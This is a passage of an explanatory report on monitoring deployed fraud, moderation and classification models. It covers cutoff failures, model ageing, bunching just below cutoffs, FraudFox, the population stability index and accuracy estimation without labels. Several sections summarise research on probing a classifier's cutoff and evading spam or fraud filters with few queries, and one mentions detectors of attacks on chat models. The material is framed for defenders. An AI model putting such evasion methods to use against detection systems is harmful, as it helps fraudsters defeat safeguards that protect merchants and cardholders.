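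The study also found that a detector can have a good AUROC and still fail at the cutoff in use. For one type of attack on one chat model, the AUROC was 0.918, yet the detector caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% cutoff. On another chat model it caught 11.4% of the same type at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, so a firm should also count errors near the cutoff it uses. In other cases the ranking itself was bad. A different detector had an AUROC of 0.09 for this type of attack, which means it nearly always gave attacks lower scores than harmless prompts.

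### Promises with little slack

A cutoff can fail even when a model's confidence falls in step with its accuracy. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) examined Jev, the commercial decision model mentioned earlier, and Laya, a similar model with open weights. In the main tests, the models had to choose the correct meaning of a request to a voice assistant from five options. Above a confidence cutoff, the model decides alone, with a promise that at least 95% or 99% of those decisions are right.

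Cutoffs were often unreliable even before anything had changed. Brom and Weigang tested a rule that chooses the lowest cutoff at which accuracy in a sample just meets the target. In 147 of 190 evaluations, the rule missed its target in clearly more than 5% of repeated samples. A cutoff that only just passes on a sample is about as likely to fall short on new cases as to hold. A rule that requires a statistical margin did not fail this way in any of the 190 evaluations.

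That margin allows for chance variation between samples, but not for a change in the cases themselves. One test used requests from the same dataset that were not in the original sample. A Laya model's overall accuracy on them was 96.5%, down from 97.5%. Even with the margin, that drop was enough to break a 99% promise in 30% of repeated samples.

They then set Jev's cutoff on English requests and tested it on the same requests in 51 other languages and regional variants. Jev's calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030, but its automatic decisions met the promised 95% accuracy in only 8 of the 51. The English cutoff let Jev decide over 99% of requests automatically, and 96.2% of those decisions were right, so accuracy could fall by only 1.2 points before missing 95%. Since the calibration error stayed low, Jev's confidence must have fallen roughly along with its accuracy, but it rarely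 fell below such a permissive cutoff.

Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect, lowering Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average and breaking the 95% guarantee in 9 of 12 tests. Typos chosen to do damage changed even highly confident answers. Brom and Weigang searched for the single typo that would hurt a Laya model most, and it changed the model's answer to 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. The median confidence in those answers had been 0.9999 before the typo.

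On some tasks, no confidence cutoff could pick out a group of answers accurate enough to accept automatically. When Jev rated political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness, only 45% of its 20 most confident answers were right, so no cutoff could support a promise of 90% accuracy. This may be due more to the task than to the model, because the text of a claim may not contain enough information to tell whether it is true.

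### How fraud and moderation models age

Researchers study how models age by training them on data from one period and testing them on later data. Many of these studies report the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1. At a fixed cutoff, F1 can fall because the model's probabilities have become less accurate or because it ranks cases less well, so a firm can't tell from F1 whether a new cutoff would help.

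It is easy to mistake the cause of a drop in detection. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* reports that one model's average detection rate on Bitcoin transactions dropped from 54% to 9% when the illicit share collapsed. The transactions themselves, or the network around them, must have changed too. The paper attributes the drop to a cutoff learned at the old base rate, but a change in the base rate alone does not alter the detection rate at a fixed cutoff. At the last time step, the illicit share was back at 11.8%, close to its level in training, and the model still caught only 4% of illicit transactions.

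Another model of illicit transactions, in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), had an AUROC of 0.977 on validation data and 0.853 on a later test period. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of transactions that are illicit, so the drop means the model got worse at ranking illicit transactions above legitimate ones. Average precision fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.537, but it also falls when illicit transactions become rarer, as they did here, so it probably exaggerates how much the model deteriorated.

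*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* found that a fraud detector got worse over four successive windows even though it scored cases by how unusual they were, which might be expected to help with unfamiliar ones. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. Retraining slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The detector was weak to begin with, so these figures may not apply to a good one.

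Many fraud studies split their data once, training a model on earlier cases and testing it on later ones. *Turning the Tables*, for instance, trains on the first six of its eight months of bank account applications and tests on the last two, and calls this common practice in the fraud field. But a single score for both test months can't show whether performance is falling steadily or dropped once.

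In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) report month-by-month figures for comment moderation. They used about 256,000 comments sent to a large German newspaper, whose moderators had checked each one before publication. They trained one classifier only on comments from before the test period, and another on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period, excluding the test comments.

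| F1 score | Earlier comments only | Comments from the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The first classifier lost 0.182 in seven months. The second lost 0.121, so part of the fall may have happened only because later comments were harder to judge. But two thirds of the second classifier's training comments also came from before the test period, so some of its loss was probably due to ageing too. The gap widened unevenly. It was smallest in January and jumped in March, when words about the pandemic became common in the comments.

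Justen and colleagues found only one earlier study of how abuse classifiers age. In that study, Florio and colleagues trained two models on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on six months of tweets starting in September 2018. Over those six months, the models' F1 scores fell by 0.227 and 0.284. A review of such work in *HALTT* (2026) also describes sharp drops on posts written long after the training period.

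Age may not be the whole explanation. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on posts from 2017 to 2022. All the models had training data running to 2021 or later, so most of the posts were no newer than that data. Performance still varied from year to year, and over the whole period most models got worse at recognizing hateful posts and better at recognizing harmless ones. A platform that tracked only the average of the two could miss that more hate was getting through.

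In moderation, a firm also has to decide what counts as accurate, because people disagree about many posts. Dogah studied how such disagreement affects recalibration, using images and pairs of sentences that many people had labelled. In all nine setups, probabilities recalibrated on the majority's answer matched the split of opinion less well than probabilities recalibrated on the split itself. The gap was much larger for sentence pairs than for images. A moderation score of 0.99 could therefore pass a check against majority votes even if a third of reviewers would have left the post up.

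### Changes that did little harm

A model's ranking doesn't always get worse with time. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, three types of model ranked loans from a later period no worse than loans from the period they were trained on, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.66. Their probabilities had calibration errors of 0.071 to 0.081, but recalibration removed 64% to 93% of the error. However, the ranking was mediocre from the start, so it had less room to get worse than a good fraud model's would.

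*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested whether calibration error grows with time since training in models that predict clicks on advertisements. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, it did not grow for any of the models. The test covered only a few days, though, and according to the paper, the results don't refute reports of decay in live systems.

Brom and Weigang built streams of requests in which they controlled what changed, and kept a Laya model and its cutoff fixed. When requests on new subjects arrived, accuracy among the automatic decisions fell by 6.0 points, and 94% of later stretches of 500 requests missed the 95% target. When the right answers for two pairs of request types were swapped (concept drift), accuracy fell by 9.5 points and 96% of stretches missed the target. But when the language switched from Portuguese to English, an obvious change, accuracy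 rose by 0.1 points and only 3% of stretches missed it. Retraining on a fixed schedule raised that share to 26%.

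## Recognizing when fraudsters are testing for the cutoff

Typing errors and unfamiliar subjects make a model less accurate whether or not anyone knows its cutoff, but a fraudster who knows the cutoff can shape payments to score just inside the approve band. Each time the firm accepts or declines a payment, the sender learns which side of the cutoff it fell on.

### How many responses it takes

Suppose the example firm's scores run from 0 to 999, and a fraudster controls one feature that moves the score steadily in one direction, such as the amount. Each well-chosen trial payment rules out half of the points where the cutoff could be, so ten responses are enough to locate it among 1,000 points (2^10 is 1,024). A finer scale would hardly help the firm, since even a million points would take only 20 responses. The fraudster doesn't need to see a score, because the amount at which the response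 changes is just as useful.

This is the easiest case for a fraudster. In practice, the cardholder's bank may decline a payment for its own reasons, the score may also depend on the hour or the device, and repeated attempts on one card may raise its score. Each response is then a less reliable sign of where the cutoff is, so the fraudster needs more trial payments. But even 50 would be hard to notice among 100,000 payments a day.

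Most models use many features, and an attacker loses something by changing them. A smaller order brings in less money, and a spam message without its sales pitch sells nothing. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many accept-or-block responses an attacker needs to find a version that gets through with close to the smallest possible loss. For linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold, that number grows only moderately (polynomially) with the number of features. If the features are continuous, like an amount, the attacker can get as close to the smallest loss as desired. If they are yes-or-no features, like the presence of a word, and changing any of them causes the same loss, the attacker can always keep the total loss within twice the smallest possible.

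Lowd and Meek tested their method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with a simulated spammer who could change which words a message contained. The spammer needed a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 responses from the filter, depending on the filter and the list of words. In more than half of the completed runs, the disguised message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The attack failed to start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer responses, since Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyze and expected that knowledge of the subject would greatly reduce the number.

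For continuous features, their attack estimates the weight of every feature. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, proved that an attacker can skip this step. The attacker needs only one case that gets through and is close to the one they want to submit, and can find it without learning most of the boundary. The result covers any model for which either the flagged cases or the accepted ones form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two cases in the region stays inside it.

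Suppose a model has 20 adjustable features and a convex flagged region, and the attacker measures total change by adding up the changes to each feature. If it takes ten halvings to narrow down the smallest change that avoids a flag, the simplest method in the paper needs at most 400 responses from the model, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than 20. If the attacker instead measures change as the straight-line distance from the original case, the number of responses needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features.

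So a firm can't assume that a secret or complicated formula will protect it. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke later derived a minimum number of queries an attacker needs, based on the entropy of a classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly how unpredictable they are to an outsider. They proved meaningful security for two standard learning methods, but only on artificial tasks.

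Nelson and colleagues also list obstacles that their theory leaves out. A real attacker may not know which features the classifier uses, may see only some of its responses, and has to send real emails or payments rather than arbitrary combinations of numbers. Their paper and Lowd and Meek's both assume that the classifier stays fixed, and leave open how well such attacks work against one that keeps changing.

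A fraudster who needs thousands of trials to find the cutoff should leave traces in the firm's records, but one who needs only ten probably won't, and one who learns the cutoff from an employee needs none. In the last two cases, the firm has to look for what fraudsters do once they know the cutoff. If going further below it means smaller orders or more work, they have a reason to stay just below it. This causes bunching, an excess of cases just inside the automatic band.

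### Do people really gather below the line?

The evidence from fraud departments is thin. Butler and colleagues expect bunching at Amazon but give no counts. In Frank on Fraud's *Uh Oh. Fraudsters Find Ways To Exploit Your Fraud Scores*, the podcast host Karisse Hendrick reports hearing from merchants about more chargebacks "1 or 2 points below the decline threshold." Her report is second-hand and also lacks counts. Many chargebacks would normally come from those scores anyway, because they are the riskiest ones still approved. Only an increase compared with earlier months, or with neighbouring scores, would suggest that fraudsters know where the cutoff is.

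According to the same article, accuracy may also fall because some fraudsters block data collection. Fraud-detection companies usually ask merchants to run scripts on their websites that collect data about visitors. When fraudsters block the scripts, the missing data lower their scores, which could put more frauds in the approve band even if no fraudster knows the cutoff. Merchants can't refuse every visitor whose browser doesn't run the scripts, because such visitors make up 20% to 30% of online traffic, according to the article, and many are only protecting their privacy.

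Better measurements come from fields other than payments. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who could get subsidized health insurance and, later, other benefits. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less. The data covered about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. After local officials learned the formula, sometime after July 1997, the distribution of scores showed a sharp break exactly at 47.

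Camacho and Conover considered several innocent explanations for the break. If families had really become poorer, scores from household surveys that didn't affect benefits should have shown a similar break, but they were smooth. Officials also hadn't started interviewing more in poor neighbourhoods. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the idea that some politicians were trading eligibility for votes. This is strong evidence that a known formula and a fixed cutoff can produce bunching, but local officials had far more control over the answers than a fraudster has over a payment firm's data.

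Banks review transactions above confidential thresholds for possible money laundering, and launderers who knew a threshold could split large sums into smaller ones to stay under it. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for this in two types of transaction at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and found no sign that the thresholds had leaked. The distribution of amounts also stayed the same when the bank changed its threshold. This makes a widespread leak less likely, though the test wouldn't detect launderers who stay far below the threshold.

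### Counting cases just below the cutoff

A firm can look for bunching by dividing the scores into narrow bins and counting the payments and frauds in each. Suppose the example firm approves everything that scores below 300. The table shows invented counts for one week near that cutoff. The expected counts come from a smooth curve fitted to the other bins.

| Score | Payments expected | Payments seen | Frauds | Share that is fraud |
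|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260–269 | 549 | 561 | 9 | 1.6% |
| 270–279 | 494 | 489 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 280–289 | 444 | 452 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 290–299 | 400 | 520 | 104 | 20% |
| 300–309 | 360 | 352 | 9 | 2.6% |
| 310–319 | 324 | 331 | 10 | 3.0% |

The last bin before the cutoff has 120 more payments than expected. When many independent people make payments, the count in a bin typically varies by about the square root of its expected value, or 20 payments here. The excess is therefore six standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance.

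The fraud rate in that bin is about nine times the rate expected from the neighbouring bins. But across the whole approve band, the fraud rate rises only from 0.103% to 0.117%, because the band contains about 680,000 payments a week. A firm that watched only the band's average would probably miss the change.

The firm can count payments the same day but may wait weeks for disputes to reveal which were fraudulent. It can shorten the wait by having people check payments from the suspicious bin. Checking 520 a week would add only about 74 a day to the 2,181 that its reviewers already handle.

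The expected count is the hardest part to get right. The firm has to leave the bins near the cutoff out of the fit, or the excess there will inflate the expected count. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) recommends Lindsey's method as simple and intuitive. The method fits a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to the histogram bins that nobody has manipulated. But the paper prefers a more elaborate method that also estimates how far from the cutoff the manipulation extends.

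Jensen and colleagues fit a polynomial to the bins away from the threshold, then add the excess just below it to the shortfall just above it. To allow for chance, they redraw the data at random 10,000 times and repeat the calculation. They treat the result as evidence of manipulation if at least 95% of the estimates are above zero.

In their simulations, the test could detect launderers splitting 0.1% of transactions when there were 250,000, but with 50,000 it missed 0.1% and detected 0.5%. The fit can also be wrong. In one version of the smaller dataset with no manipulation, the estimate was −0.46% instead of zero, an error large enough to hide a real effect. In the invented week, if the expected count of 400 could be off by 30, the combined standard deviation would be 36 and the excess only 3.3 standard deviations.

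The shortfall above the cutoff may be less useful for fraud scores than for amounts of money. Someone who splits a $12,000 deposit removes one transaction from just above a $10,000 threshold. But with a cutoff of 300, frauds that now score 295 might otherwise have scored anywhere from 300 to 999, so the shortfall could be spread too thinly to see. Some may be new frauds, sent because earlier ones worked, and these create no shortfall.

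Economists also test formally for a jump in the density of cases at the cutoff, using a method McCrary proposed in 2008. It estimates the density just below the cutoff using only cases from that side, does the same above it, and checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. McCrary's version requires the user to sort the cases into bins first, and the choice of bins can affect the result. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) describes a version that needs no bins because it smooths the running total of cases instead of a histogram. The user has to choose only how wide a range around the cutoff to use, and the paper provides a way to choose it from the data.

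A firm should decide in advance which bin to test. If counts varied only by chance, testing only the bin below the cutoff each day, with an alarm at three standard deviations, would give a false alarm about once every two years. Testing 100 bins a day would give about one a week.

### Trial payments and near-copies

A firm may also see fraudsters searching for the cutoff. The best-documented kind of trial payment is card testing, which Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* defines as trying stolen card details to find out which still work. According to Clover's *Protect Ecommerce merchants from card testing fraud*, fraudsters start with a small purchase, such as $1, and move on to larger ones if it succeeds. If it fails, they learn that the site has fraud detection.

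Most warning signs are bursts of activity. Stripe tells merchants to look for a spike in failed or blocked payments and for small payments under nonsensical names. J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?* adds a sudden rise in the number of different cards tried per minute, often from one address or device. Mastercard's *Card testing fraud explained* describes a series of small purchases by one user with different card numbers as an obvious case of card testing. A firm that counts only payments will miss some testing, because many testers prefer to save a card to an account without buying anything, which usually leaves no trace on the cardholder's statement.

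Most card testers only want to know whether a card works, so card testing doesn't prove that anyone is looking for the cutoff. These testers change the card number and may keep everything else the same. Someone searching for a cutoff would be more likely to send near-identical payments that differ in one feature, such as the amount, with some accepted and others refused. A firm can look for such groups of payments and then check whether the later payments in each group cluster just below the cutoff.

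The Colombian study used near-copies in a similar way. Camacho and Conover identified municipalities where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% had scores below 47, and 91% had been interviewed after 1997, when the formula became well known to officials. The timing is stronger evidence of manipulation than the low scores, since many families were poor enough to qualify honestly. The 97% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all families who scored below 47.

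Card testing also distorts a firm's data. Stripe warns that a high decline rate can make all of a merchant's payments look riskier to banks, even after the testing has stopped. It also warns that revenue from successful tests can look like revenue from good new customers. If the firm trains its next model on the successful tests before any disputes arrive, the model may classify similar payments as safe.

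### Drift and innocent causes

Ordinary drift is unlikely to stop at the firm's cutoff. Suppose a holiday brings 30% more payments at every score. The 290–299 bin would again contain 520 payments instead of 400, but the bin below it would rise from 444 to 577 and the bin above it from 360 to 468. Bunching, by contrast, raises one or a few bins on one side of the cutoff.

A bump below the cutoff still doesn't prove fraud, because several harmless things can cause one:

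- The model may give many payments the same score. Decision trees often do this, and so do models that fill in a standard value when data are missing.
- A concert or a popular product may bring thousands of nearly identical honest orders, whose shared score happens to lie just below the line.
- A merchant may retry failed subscription payments many times. Stripe warns that an extreme burst of retries can look like card testing.
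- The firm may ask customers who score slightly too high for another document and then score them again, which moves honest people from just above the cutoff to just below it.

The first two causes are unrelated to the cutoff, so a bump they produce should stay where it is when the firm moves the cutoff. If the firm lowers the cutoff from 300 to 280 and the bump moves to 270–279, someone or something is responding to the cutoff. A bump caused by the firm's own rescoring would also move, but staff can check their records for rescoring.

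People who deliberately stay below a cutoff may not be hiding any other crime. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and arranging deposits to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was earned legally. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reviewed how federal tax investigators enforced this rule. The investigators relied mainly on patterns of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after seizing their money. Most of the seizures involved legal business funds, with $17.1 million taken in 231 such cases. The owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had considered them.

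A payment firm would make a similar mistake if it blocked every payment scoring 290 to 299. In the invented week, four out of five payments in that bin were legitimate. The bump is a good reason to check those payments, but the firm should decide whether to block each one based on what the check finds.

### How FraudFox responds

Butler and colleagues describe FraudFox, an Amazon system that retrains on the orders where they expect bunching. It combines weighted scores from several risk models, which the paper calls oracles. It then uses the combined score and the order's price to decide whether to pass the order or have a person investigate it.

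The line between the two is a curve, because a wrong decision costs more on an expensive order. Butler and colleagues derive it by comparing the expected profit from passing an order with that from investigating it. They pass an order worth v if its probability of fraud is below

(c + f + vm) / (vd + vm + f)

where c is the cost of an investigation, f is the cost of annoying an honest customer, m is the profit margin, and d is the share of the price lost to an undetected fraud. With invented values of $5 for c, $20 for f, 0.1 for m and 0.9 for d, Amazon would pass a $50 order with a fraud probability of up to 43% but a $500 order only up to 14%. Frauds could therefore gather anywhere along the curve. To find them, a firm would have to sort orders into bins by their distance from the curve, since bins based on the score alone would mix orders with different cutoffs.

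FraudFox adapts in four steps:

1. When the true outcome of an order becomes known, the system measures the order's distance from the curve.
2. It gives the order an importance of β · exp(−α · distance), where α and β are adjustable settings. With β at 1 and α at 10, an order 0.01 from the curve counts 0.90, one at 0.1 counts 0.37, and one at 0.5 counts less than 0.01.
3. It updates the weights of the oracles with an extended Kalman filter, a method that corrects an estimate a little with each new observation. The correction is larger when the prediction was further off or the current weights are less certain.
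4. It gradually forgets old data by treating the current weights as less certain than they would otherwise be, so that new orders change them more.

Nobody knows the best values of α and β in advance, so the system tries many combinations. It keeps those that offer the best trade-offs between the number of investigations and the amount of fraud caught per investigation. Staff can switch to another combination if, say, more investigators become available.

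This is a sensible response if frauds gather near the curve. But if fraudsters find a disguise that puts their orders deep inside the approve band, those orders will get almost no weight because they are far from the curve. Continuous updating also can't remove the delay in labels.

The published results for FraudFox are limited to one chart from the live system and one test on artificial data. The chart compares missed fraud with and without FraudFox. Butler and colleagues call the reduction in losses "visible" but give no percentage. The test uses two oracles, one almost perfect and one almost useless, which suddenly swap roles. Losses jump at the swap and stay high if the weights are fixed. Both adaptive versions recover, and the one that forgets old data recovers faster.

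These results suggest that updating the weights helps when some oracles get worse and others get better. Neither test measures the effect of giving more importance to orders near the curve, because neither compares FraudFox with a version that lacks only that feature. The paper doesn't report how many frauds were just below the curve before and after the launch, so it is unclear whether the system reduced bunching.

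## Monitoring scores before the true outcomes are known

FraudFox can adjust its weights only once it has an order's true outcome. Until then, a firm has the features and scores of today's payments but few of their true outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, describes shifts in a model's inputs and predictions as stand-ins for its accuracy when true outcomes are missing.

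The easiest substitute for true outcomes is the number of cases in each band, which the firm counts anyway. With a little more work, it can compare the distribution of scores with an earlier period's, and then compare each input feature the same way. Estimating accuracy takes the most work, because the firm also needs old labelled cases and an assumption about what has changed since.

### Counting the cases in each band

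When fraud triples from 1% to 3% in the standing example, the machine blocks 1,897 payments a day instead of 699. If customers pay independently, a daily count of 699 normally varies by about 26. The rise is about 45 times that, so the firm would see it on the first day.

Real counts vary more than that because of weekends, sales and paydays, so it makes sense to compare a Saturday with recent Saturdays. If the firm is confident that only the base rate has changed, it can also put the new block share into the earlier formula and get the right answer, 3%.

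### The population stability index

Banks often reduce such comparisons to one number, the population stability index (PSI). A bank sorts its cases into bins and compares each bin's current share of cases, p, with its share in a reference period, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

Every bin whose share has changed adds a positive amount to the total, whether the share rose or fell. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes the usual thresholds to a textbook by Lewis. A total below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one.

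The table works out the index for the three bands when fraud triples.

| Band | Share at 1% fraud (q) | Share at 3% fraud (p) | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 97.12% | 95.36% | −0.0176 | −0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Review | 2.18% | 2.74% | 0.0056 | 0.229 | 0.0013 |
| Block | 0.70% | 1.90% | 0.0120 | 0.998 | 0.0120 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.014 |

The result is about a seventh of the lowest threshold, so the firm would consider its payments stable. But fraud among approved payments has roughly tripled, from 0.10% to 0.31%.

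The index stays low because it multiplies each bin's proportional change by the change in its share of all payments. The block band holds so few payments that it adds only 0.012 to the index even when their number nearly triples. The index also misses 200 extra frauds in the approve band because they hardly change the size of a bin of 95,000 payments.

Splitting a bin never lowers the index, but when only the base rate changes, there is a limit to how much finer bins can raise it. The index would be highest for a perfect model that gave all frauds one score and all good payments another. The shares of payments in those two bins would go from 1% and 99% to 3% and 97%, for an index of 0.022. No other set of bins or input feature can give a higher value. With the example's three bands, fraud would have to reach about 8% of payments before the index reached 0.1. By then, the fraud rate among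 approvals would be more than eight times as high as at the start.

Fine bins are still useful if the firm reads each one separately. In the invented week described earlier, the excess just below the cutoff was obvious in its own bin, but that bin would add only about 0.00005 to an index covering all 700,000 of that week's payments.

### What is wrong with the usual tests

The usual thresholds for the index also ignore the number of cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to account for this by drawing many random samples from the reference shares and measuring how large the index gets by chance. With three bands and 100,000 payments a day, chance alone would push the index above about 0.00006 on only one day in twenty, so 0.014 is far larger than chance would usually produce.

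Du Pisanie and colleagues tested the index on simulated groups of 10,000 loan applicants with ten attributes each, so that they would know the right answer. In one group, they moved about 5% of the applicants to a different category in each of six attributes. For example, the share who were already customers fell from 80% to 75%. The index for these attributes ranged from 0.008 to 0.024, which counts as no substantial change, although the average probability of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%.

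In another simulation, the share of applicants with no credit card from another provider fell from 50% to 30%. The index was 0.20, only a "small" change. Du Pisanie and colleagues also made recent credit enquiries less common, which lowered risk and offset the effect of the extra cards. The average probability of default fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%, so a bank that monitored only the average would have missed both changes.

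The index can also raise false alarms. The researchers had not changed the distribution of applicants' outstanding balances, but the index for that variable became infinite because a few applicants fell into a bin that had been empty in the reference data. A bank can avoid this by merging nearly empty bins, but in fraud monitoring those bins are often the important ones.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, has the opposite fault of flagging trivial changes when samples are large. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large. In an example with 100,000 customers, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. Most practitioners would ignore this change, but the test gives it a probability of only 0.15%. A firm that ran the test on 100,000 payments a day would probably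 get an alarm every weekend, when the mix of payments shifts.

Du Pisanie and colleagues consider several replacements. The next table applies three of them, along with the PSI, to the day when fraud triples.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mark for a notable change | Value when fraud triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Formula above | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Overlap | Add up the smaller of p and q in each bin | None | 98.2% |
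| Weighted effect size | Divide each bin's change by √(q(1 − q)), then average, weighting by q | 0.1 | 0.104 |
| Largest relative change | Take the biggest change as a fraction of q | 0.2 in one example | 1.71 |

The overlap is the easiest to explain, since it means 98.2% of payments are distributed as before. But it treats all payments alike, so a rare problem hardly affects it. The largest relative change is the only measure here that gives a clear alarm. According to the critique, it reacts too strongly to small categories. It reached 0.24 for income, whose distribution had not changed, because one category held only about 3% of applicants. For a fraud team, that sensitivity is useful if there are enough payments. A 20% change in the block band is 140 payments a day, over five times the variation expected by chance.

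None of these measures shows what a change does to the outcome, as du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge.

### Watching the input features

Features can help explain a change in the scores. If blocks and payments from one country both double in the same week, staff know to check that country's payments first. Features can also reveal a new mix of payments before it affects any score band, as in the Belgian study that inferred the calendar from card payments.

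Testing many features, like testing many score bins, produces more false alarms. If each daily test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 200 features will produce about two a day. The firm also has to work out why a feature's values shifted. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit for marketing. Every potential customer then has one more credit enquiry on file and gets a riskier score, but nobody has become riskier. A stability measure would raise the same alarm if customers really were applying for more loans.

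Features are a poor way to detect that fraud has become more common if it looks the same as before. The ceiling of 0.022 applies to features as well as to the score, and most features separate fraud from good payments much less well than the score does.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A firm can try to estimate its error rate directly. The simplest method, average confidence, averages the model's confidence in each of its decisions (0.99 for an approved payment scored 0.01). If the scores are calibrated, this average equals the share of decisions that are correct.

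Overall accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. In the running example, a system that approved every payment would be right 99% of the time. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends the averaging to other measures. It counts a blocked payment scored 0.9 as 0.9 of a fraud caught and 0.1 of an honest payment blocked. The firm adds up these fractions to estimate precision, the detection rate or any other measure based on such counts.

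*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the idea separately to each verdict of a safety classifier and notes that the estimate holds "within calibration, not through drift." *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) also assumes calibrated scores and no concept drift. It warns that CBPE may understate a change in performance if concept drift occurs, and reports lower accuracy in preliminary tests on data with concept drift.

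CBPE's estimates are wrong when the scores are stale. In the running example, suppose each payment's score is its band's old fraud rate, and fraud triples. CBPE would estimate fraud among approved payments at 0.10% when it is really 0.31%, and block precision at 86% when it is 95%. Correcting the scores for the new base rate, as described earlier, would fix both estimates, but only if fraudulent payments still look the same as before.

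*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's error rate without treating the model's confidence as the probability that it is right. Suppose a moderation model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled posts. The platform finds the confidence below which 100 of the 1,000 posts fall, say 0.70. If 160 of this week's 1,000 unlabelled posts have a confidence below 0.70, the platform estimates an error rate of 16% for this week.

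Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many datasets. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for some of them, after temperature scaling on the original data.

| Test data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| New pictures of familiar kinds of object | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| 13 broad image categories, familiar subtypes | 10.9 | 4.2 |
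| The same 13 categories, new subtypes | 21.6 | 6.6 |
| 26 categories of objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was clearly better, but both methods did worst on new subtypes, the test closest to a new kind of scam. Even the average error of seven points on online comments is too large for a platform that has promised to keep wrongful removals below 5%.

ATC works when the model has low confidence in its new errors. In the invented week with bunching, about 700 of the 680,000 approved payments would normally be fraud, so the firm would set the threshold to count the 700 riskiest-looking approvals as fraud. The 120 extra payments just below the cutoff would raise that count to about 820 and the estimated fraud rate from 0.103% to about 0.12%, close to the true rate of 0.117%. But if the fraudsters had aimed for a score of 50 instead of 295, the estimate would not have changed.

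### One set of scores, two error rates

Better use of the same information cannot remove this weakness. Garg and colleagues prove, much as Deng does, that even complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data is not enough to determine a model's accuracy on the new data. That also requires assumptions about the shift strong enough to determine the probability of each label given the features.

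They illustrate this with two kinds of shift that produce identical unlabelled data. Suppose the firm in the standing example sees 95,360 approvals, 2,743 reviews and 1,897 blocks. Either kind of shift could explain these counts. Fraud may have tripled while looking the same as before (label shift). Or customers may be making risky kinds of payment more often, with the risk of each kind unchanged (covariate shift), so that every band keeps its old fraud rate.

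| | If it is label shift | If it is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud among all payments | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Fraud among approvals | 0.31% | 0.10% |
| Precision of the block band | 95% | 86% |

The firm has broken its promise about approvals if the change is label shift, but not if it is covariate shift. The band counts fit both explanations equally well, and Garg and colleagues' proof implies that more detailed scores would not always distinguish between them.

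### Following a gradual change

One assumption is that cases change slowly. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, use it to carry old labels forward in small steps. Their method, IUPM, matches this month's cases to similar cases from last month, matches those to the month before, and continues back to the last month with labels. It matches them by optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total distance between them is smallest. Each new case then gets a mixture of labels from the old cases at the end of its chain.

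The method relies on similar cases in consecutive periods having similar chances of being bad. Under that assumption, Koebler and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimate's error, but the limit grows with every step, so they also measure uncertainty by how much the inherited labels disagree. When this uncertainty exceeds a set level, people label the cases that contribute most to it, and those labels replace the inherited ones.

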